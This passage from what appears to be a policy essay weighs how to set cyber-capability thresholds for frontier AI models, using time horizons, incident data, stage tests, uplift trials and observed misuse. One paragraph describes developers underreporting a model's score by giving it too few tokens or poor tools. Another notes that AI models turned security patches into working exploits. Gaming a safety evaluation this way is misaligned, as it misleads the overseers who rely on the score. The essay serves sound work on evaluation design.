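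Defenders can use the lag to prepare. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models became widely available. If defenders need longer than the lag, the warning has to come before a closed model reaches the level of concern. Suppose they need 12 months to prepare for a horizon of 80 hours. With a lag of six and a half months, the warning is due five and a half months before a closed model reaches 80 hours, when the horizon is about 36 hours. With a lag of four months, it is due when the horizon is about 25 hours.

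### Objections to a number

The procedure uses incident data to find out how much human work an attack contains, and current tests to measure AI time horizons. Incident data arrive too late to track AI. Mandiant published its figures for 2025 in 2026, and time horizons that double every 4.7 months grow almost sixfold in a year. The human work in an attack depends on victims' networks and changes more slowly.

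A harder problem is that the data depends on which attacks criminals choose to carry out. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that criminals do no more work than they have to, and that flaws several years old still work well enough for them. If he is right, the rarity of AI-built zero-day attacks shows little about whether criminals could build them. Attackers' choices also affect how long intrusions last. Murray and colleagues quote the security company Secureworks, which found that ransomware crews' average stay in a victim's network fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to under 24 hours in 2023, probably because they had switched to simpler attacks to avoid detection. A developer that mistook the shorter stay for faster work would misjudge how quickly people can hack.

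The best reply is to base the threshold on what an attack requires and treat observed use as a minimum. This only partly solves the problem, because the requirements also change. When extortionists stop encrypting files, as the Cl0p group increasingly has, the attack has fewer stages and its longest task may be shorter, in which case the threshold should be lower.

Publishing a number also gives developers a target. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise cyber tasks. The model then scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. It was still six to seven months behind the leading closed models on Epoch AI's broader index, so anyone relying on CyberGym alone would have wrongly thought that the gap had closed.

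Developers are usually tempted to understate a model's score on a safety threshold rather than overstate it, because crossing the threshold means spending money or delaying a release. A developer could give the model too few tokens or poor tools and report a score just below the threshold. Outside evaluators with private tests and a fixed minimum budget would make this harder. A qualitative threshold leaves the same temptation in place and makes the result harder to check.

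Horizon tests also have a limited range. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so that suite can't show whether a model has reached a 33-hour trigger. Longer tasks are expensive mainly because people have to be timed on them, but they are affordable. If three experts each did ten 40-hour tasks, the work would take 150 eight-hour days in total. At the £1,100 to £1,500 a day that Cyberis lists for security testers, that would cost £165,000 to £225,000. Until such tasks exist, a developer can do what OpenAI does and assume that a model has crossed a threshold when tests can't rule it out.

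A fixed threshold would eventually become too strict if defenders improved faster than attackers. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their model because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders. Work listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives some support for this. For six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders had already repaired the flaws, but an attacker could locate them from the repairs. A developer should therefore raise a threshold only when agents start to fail on ranges that copy the defences companies actually have, and not because better defences exist.

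### Other kinds of trigger

A developer could set a threshold for each stage of an attack instead of using time horizons. Evasion would be the obvious stage to choose, because leading models have improved least at it. A jump from about half to 90% in Irregular's evasion tests would matter far more than another gain in exploiting flaws. Stage tests also don't require timing how long people take. But success at separate stages doesn't guarantee a complete attack, as GPT-5.5's results in AgentCyberRange showed. An attacker may also avoid a difficult stage by buying a password or asking a person for help. Stage tests therefore work better alongside a whole-attack test than in place of one.

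Measuring uplift to people comes closest to what most developers' thresholds describe. A randomised trial like RAND's gives direct evidence of what AI adds, but these trials are slow. RAND tested chatbots from 2025, and agents could soon complete all of the trial's challenges. Murray and colleagues add that nobody can run a realistic trial with a leading state's hackers, and that a trial can't measure models that don't exist yet. Trials could still improve Murray and colleagues' risk model by replacing some of the experts' guesses with measurements, especially for less skilled attackers.

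Observed misuse is the most convincing trigger, because nobody has to argue about whether a test resembles a real attack. A developer could promise to strengthen its safeguards if it confirms, for example, that a model has carried out an extortion attack without human direction. For a closed model, this trigger may be acceptable when the first few attacks would do limited harm, since the developer can restrict the model afterwards. It is a poor trigger for catastrophic attacks, because the first one may already cause the harm that the safeguards were meant to prevent. It also fails for open-weight models, because their developers can't see how people use them and can't take the weights back once an investigator reports misuse.
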